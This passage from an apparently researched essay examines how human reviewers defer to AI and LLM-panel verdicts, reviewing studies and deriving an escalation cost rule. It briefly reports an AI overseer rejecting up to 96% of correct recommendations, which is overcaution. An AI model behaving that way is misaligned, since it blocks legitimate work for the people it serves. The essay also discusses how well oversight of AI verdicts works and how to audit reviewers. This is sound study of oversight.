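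The participants were 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each judged 50 cases from one of three tasks, predicting whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. For each case, they made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then read the advisers' predictions one at a time, each with a short explanation, and made a final choice.

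In the main study, 260 participants saw one, three or five advisers. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each tree's prediction into prose.

People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. They did better with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% versus 64%). Five advisers brought no further gain, and the number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task.

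How the advisers' votes split mattered more than how many advisers there were. On the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when a two-to-one majority was wrong. The table instead shows how often people gave up their first answer, and adds cases in which the panel was right and the person was wrong.

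| Task and vote | Switched to a right panel | Switched to a wrong panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

The two numbers in each row are similar. People responded strongly to the vote but hardly distinguished good advice from bad, even though they had read an explanation from every adviser. A dissenting adviser therefore made them more stubborn in general. This helped them keep right answers on the income task, but it also halved the rate at which they accepted corrections they needed.

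Following a unanimous panel was still often sensible. When a person's first answer on the income task differed from a unanimous panel's, the final answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 51% when the panel had split. The votes came from how the trees handled each case and were not assigned by Tsuchiya and Baba, so the unanimous cases were probably easier.

With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the share of people who switched to the majority from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Accuracy rose after four-to-one advice on all three tasks, but did not improve after three-to-two advice on any of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and people's confidence did fall in the three-to-two cases. But the advice may also have been too weak to help, because two advisers on each side cancel out and leave the evidence of only one.

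Some participants described both kinds of pressure in their comments. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another found repeated similar opinions "pressuring". There was little sign of diffused responsibility. Participants rated how far responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. Average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.7, and were not consistently higher for panels than for a single adviser. In a second study, three advisers had names, faces and a conversational tone, which changed neither accuracy nor the rate of switching.

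Real reviewers could defer more or less than these crowdworkers. The participants had no training in the tasks, and nothing serious depended on their answers. But they had to answer before seeing any advice and then pass a check that they had read it, which a hurried reviewer would not do. Language models can also produce longer arguments than a decision tree with a few sentences attached.

The informational pressure to agree with the jurors would be reasonable if they were independent, but Kohli's nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A reviewer who sees nine matching verdicts on a screen may count them as nine independent votes.

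### Overseeing a model that is usually right

Telling people that a model makes mistakes does not necessarily help them find those mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The model had the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. The participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, still below the model's 75%.

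That shortfall arose because people failed to correct many of the model's errors and also rejected some of its correct answers. On the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, people ended with the right answer in 72 cases, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The overall figures also imply that people rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, and so lost more right answers than they gained by correcting its errors.

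More time and better pay did not change the result much. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to check GPT-4's answers online. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes on each. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also gave them a list of points to research. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

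These people were overseeing a model that knew more than they did. In Chow's rule, *h* was larger than *p*, so no method of presenting the answers could have made consulting them worthwhile unless it added something new. An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably helped. Participants could have achieved some of the gain simply by answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't. A moderation reviewer who knows the local slang, or a doctor who has examined the patient, may have a similar advantage over a panel.

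### A court that rejected nothing

People can be passive reviewers even without a machine. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, an American court can grant a default judgment, but it must first check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests from debt buyers in Los Angeles. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have ruled out any judgment. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case, and a file averages 55 pages.

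The researchers then built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check each file against seven requirements. It supports every recommendation with quotations or tables from the file, which the user can see highlighted on the original page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group had the assistant and the other did not.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time than unaided students. They rejected 82% of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 73% for unaided students, and spotted 94% of the errors that should have reduced the sum, compared with 61%. The first comparison is based on only 11 defective cases and the second on only 18.

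The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases, they accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had reached the right answer, so the citations may have reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Platforms want reviewers to be more accurate than the machine alone, and students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than it was on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were not statistically significant.

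The difference in task may explain much of the contrast with Recchia's participants. A student can check a quoted payment date in seconds, whereas a layperson can't easily check a claim about surgery. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. But the study of students doesn't show what the assistant would do for attorneys with four minutes per case.

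### Reviewers who ignore good advice

Some people give a machine too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Some physicians may have rejected its good answers, and others may have asked it the wrong questions.

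The mammogram readers who missed so many unmarked cancers could still dismiss some of the tool's false alarms. On cases where it marked a harmless area, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Readers can examine a marked area and reject it, but they have no specific place to check when the tool misses a cancer. Moderation may have a similar asymmetry, because a *remove* verdict usually points to a phrase that the reviewer can read in context, while a wrong *keep* doesn't show what the jurors overlooked.

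Other imaging results are more encouraging. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at the real lesions. In the study by Kim and colleagues, false alarms strongly affected three trainees, who called 63% of the harmless spots certainly normal when working alone but only 23% when the tool had marked them. Three very experienced specialists called 63% certainly normal in both cases.

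Experience does not always fully protect reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Later, the very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

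### What deference does to the cost rule

Chow's rule escalates a case when *p* − *h* exceeds *r*/*C*. If *h* comes from reviewers who did not see the machine's verdict, the rule overstates the value of a review in a pipeline where reviewers do see it.

Suppose reviewers simply follow the machine in a share *d* of cases and decide for themselves in the rest. After a review, the chance of error is *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *h*. The review has then lowered it by only (1 − *d*)(*p* − *h*), so escalation pays when

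(1 − *d*)(*p* − *h*) > *r*/*C*

In the running example, an error costs 200, a review costs 10, and an independent reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong. With no deference, a case should go to a person when *p* is above 0.10. With *d* = 0.6, the gap between *p* and *h* must exceed 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, which raises the threshold to 0.175. The table gives the threshold for some values of *d* from experiments.

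| Source of the value | *d* | Escalate when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No deference | 0 | 0.10 |
| Radiologists in Milan given deliberately wrong advice | about 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Income task, two-to-one panel | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| Income task, unanimous panel | 0.79 | 0.288 |

The Milan figure comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. None of these values comes from reviewers of escalated cases, so a platform should use them only to see how much deference could matter.

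The last row weakens the case for having people review unanimous verdicts, whether as an audit or because the law requires it. Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts, which would justify review if reviewers never made mistakes. If they instead followed a unanimous panel 79% of the time, review would lower the error rate by only 1.9 points and would no longer be worthwhile. Reviewing split verdicts is easier to justify, because *p* is higher and people seem to defer less.

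A single value of *d* assumes that people follow right and wrong verdicts equally often. That fits Tsuchiya and Baba's results fairly well, but some reviewers can tell the two apart. A more general version uses the share *a* of wrong verdicts that reviewers correct and the share *b* of right verdicts that they wrongly overturn. A review then lowers the error rate by

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

In Recchia's first experiment, *p* was 0.25, *a* was about 0.38 and *b* about 0.18. The result is 0.095 − 0.135, or −0.04, which matches the fall in accuracy from the model's 75% to the participants' 71%, so the reviews would not have been worth doing even if they were free.

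Deference can also corrupt the numbers the platform uses in the rule. Suppose a panel is wrong on 20% of one kind of case, and reviewers follow it 60% of the time and are otherwise always right. They will overturn only 8% of its verdicts. If the platform adds their decisions to its calibration set as the correct answers, it will estimate *p* at 0.08 and stop escalating cases it should send to people.

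### What to show the reviewer, and when

The simplest remedy is to ask for the reviewer's verdict before showing the panel's. The anchoring experiment suggests this should help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing AI feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students).

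Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's answer isn't enough to stop reviewers from following the AI when it is wrong. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment gave a first verdict, yet on the income task they abandoned most of their right answers when a unanimous panel was wrong. The X-ray study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so we can't tell from it how much harm the first verdict prevented.

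The reviewer should record both an opinion about the facts and a decision about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended the next step. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the trainees classified the case correctly, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. A moderator could likewise note that a post quotes abuse and still remove it to match the AI's verdict.

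Asking for a first verdict also lets the platform measure *d*. If 300 of a reviewer's first verdicts differ from the panel's, and the reviewer switches to the panel's answer in 180 of those cases, *d* is 0.6. The platform needs later outcomes to know whether the switches were improvements.

It could also hide the panel's verdict, which sets *d* to zero. On ordinary cases this would often waste useful advice, since the advice in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment raised people's accuracy overall. But the pipeline usually escalates cases because its own verdict is least reliable on them. Hiding the verdict therefore makes the most sense after a split, provided that reviewers still get any evidence the jurors found.

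If the platform shows the jurors' views, it can present the reasons on each side in place of the synthesising agent's single account. Recchia and colleagues tried something close to this in their first experiment, showing half the participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Those participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they were worse at judging their own chance of being right.

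Showing reviewers the dissent is therefore a promising remedy, though the evidence for it is modest. For the screenshot, the reviewer might see one juror's argument for removing the post beside another's for keeping it. Leaving out the vote count would remove some of the pressure to side with the majority. Two arguments would also be easier to compare than five opinions, although nobody has tested that format on escalated cases.

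Reasons help most when the reviewer can check them. Explanations alone do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The quotations in the court study worked better, perhaps because they prompted the students to go back to the file. If a juror claims that "the caption never condemns the slur", the reviewer should see the caption alongside the claim.

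General warnings and training have worked less well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given advice with errors planted in half the cases still scored 14 points lower than those given the unaltered advice.

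A warning tied to the individual case did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. It suggests that a panel could also be used to warn reviewers about one model's answer, but the light would stay green whenever the three models shared that model's mistake.

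### Telling a good panel from a passive reviewer

A low overturn rate can mean that the panel is usually right or that reviewers rarely correct its mistakes. If the panel is wrong on 50 of 1,000 escalated cases and the reviewers correct every error, the overturn rate is 5%. If the panel is wrong on 200 and the reviewers correct a quarter of them, the rate is also 5%. The overturn rate is more informative when the panel's error rate changes suddenly. If a new model doubles the error rate on audited cases while the overturn rate stays flat, the reviewers are probably not noticing the additional errors.

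A platform can separate the two explanations by planting test cases, as the bank could to check its loan officer. If it plants 40 wrong verdicts and its reviewers correct 12, their catch rate, *a*, is about 30%, with a 95% interval from roughly 17% to 47%, so even 40 cases give only a rough estimate. The planted errors should also resemble the panel's real ones, since obvious mistakes are easier to catch and would inflate the catch rate.

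The platform also needs to plant correct verdicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why, although it tested AI overseers rather than people. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's conditions, and caught at least 99% of the faulty ones. But one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as they came with more detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked them. That overseer would have scored nearly full marks on a test that contained only errors. A human reviewer who has learned that the queue contains planted errors could become too suspicious in the same way.

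Reviewers also need enough time to disagree, since no change to the screen will make them check 55 pages in four minutes. The Los Angeles court spent about four minutes per case and granted every request in the sample, while unaided students with up to ten minutes rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The students also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so time may explain only part of the difference.

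Agreeing with the machine verdict should not be much easier than overruling it. If a reviewer can approve a verdict with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the fastest way to clear the queue is to approve everything. A radiologist in the aneurysm study described a similar burden, because doctors who had seen the AI's finding expected a justification for any contrary opinion. A platform could ask for a short reason in both cases.

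A reviewer's reversal of the machine verdict must also take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action, from a gate, which stops it. In a moderation pipeline, a reviewer's *keep* should restore the post without another agent's approval.

### A trial that would settle the question

These experiments cover crowdworkers, students and doctors, most of whom saw advice from a single system. None of them tested reviewers on cases that a panel of language models had escalated. A platform with an existing queue could do so by randomly assigning what the reviewer sees:

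1. The case alone.
2. The case with the synthesising agent's verdict and merged reasons.
3. The case alone until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, and then the same verdict and reasons.
4. The case with the strongest argument on each side, without a verdict or a vote count.

The comparison should include both split verdicts and unanimous verdicts escalated for legal reasons, because reviewers may defer to one kind more than the other. It should use cases whose right answer becomes known later, such as disputed payments. It should measure how many wrong verdicts reviewers correct, how many right ones they overturn, and how long each review takes. These measurements would be used directly in the cost rule.

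The number of cases the trial needs depends on how often the panel is wrong. Each group needs about 95 wrong verdicts to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. If the panel is wrong on 37% of its splits, as Kohli's was, that means roughly 260 split cases per group. Distinguishing 40% from 50% requires more than 1,000 per group. The trial would need still more cases if a few reviewers handled most of them, since one person's decisions tend to be similar. It should also run under the normal time limits, because reviewers may defer less when a study gives them extra time.
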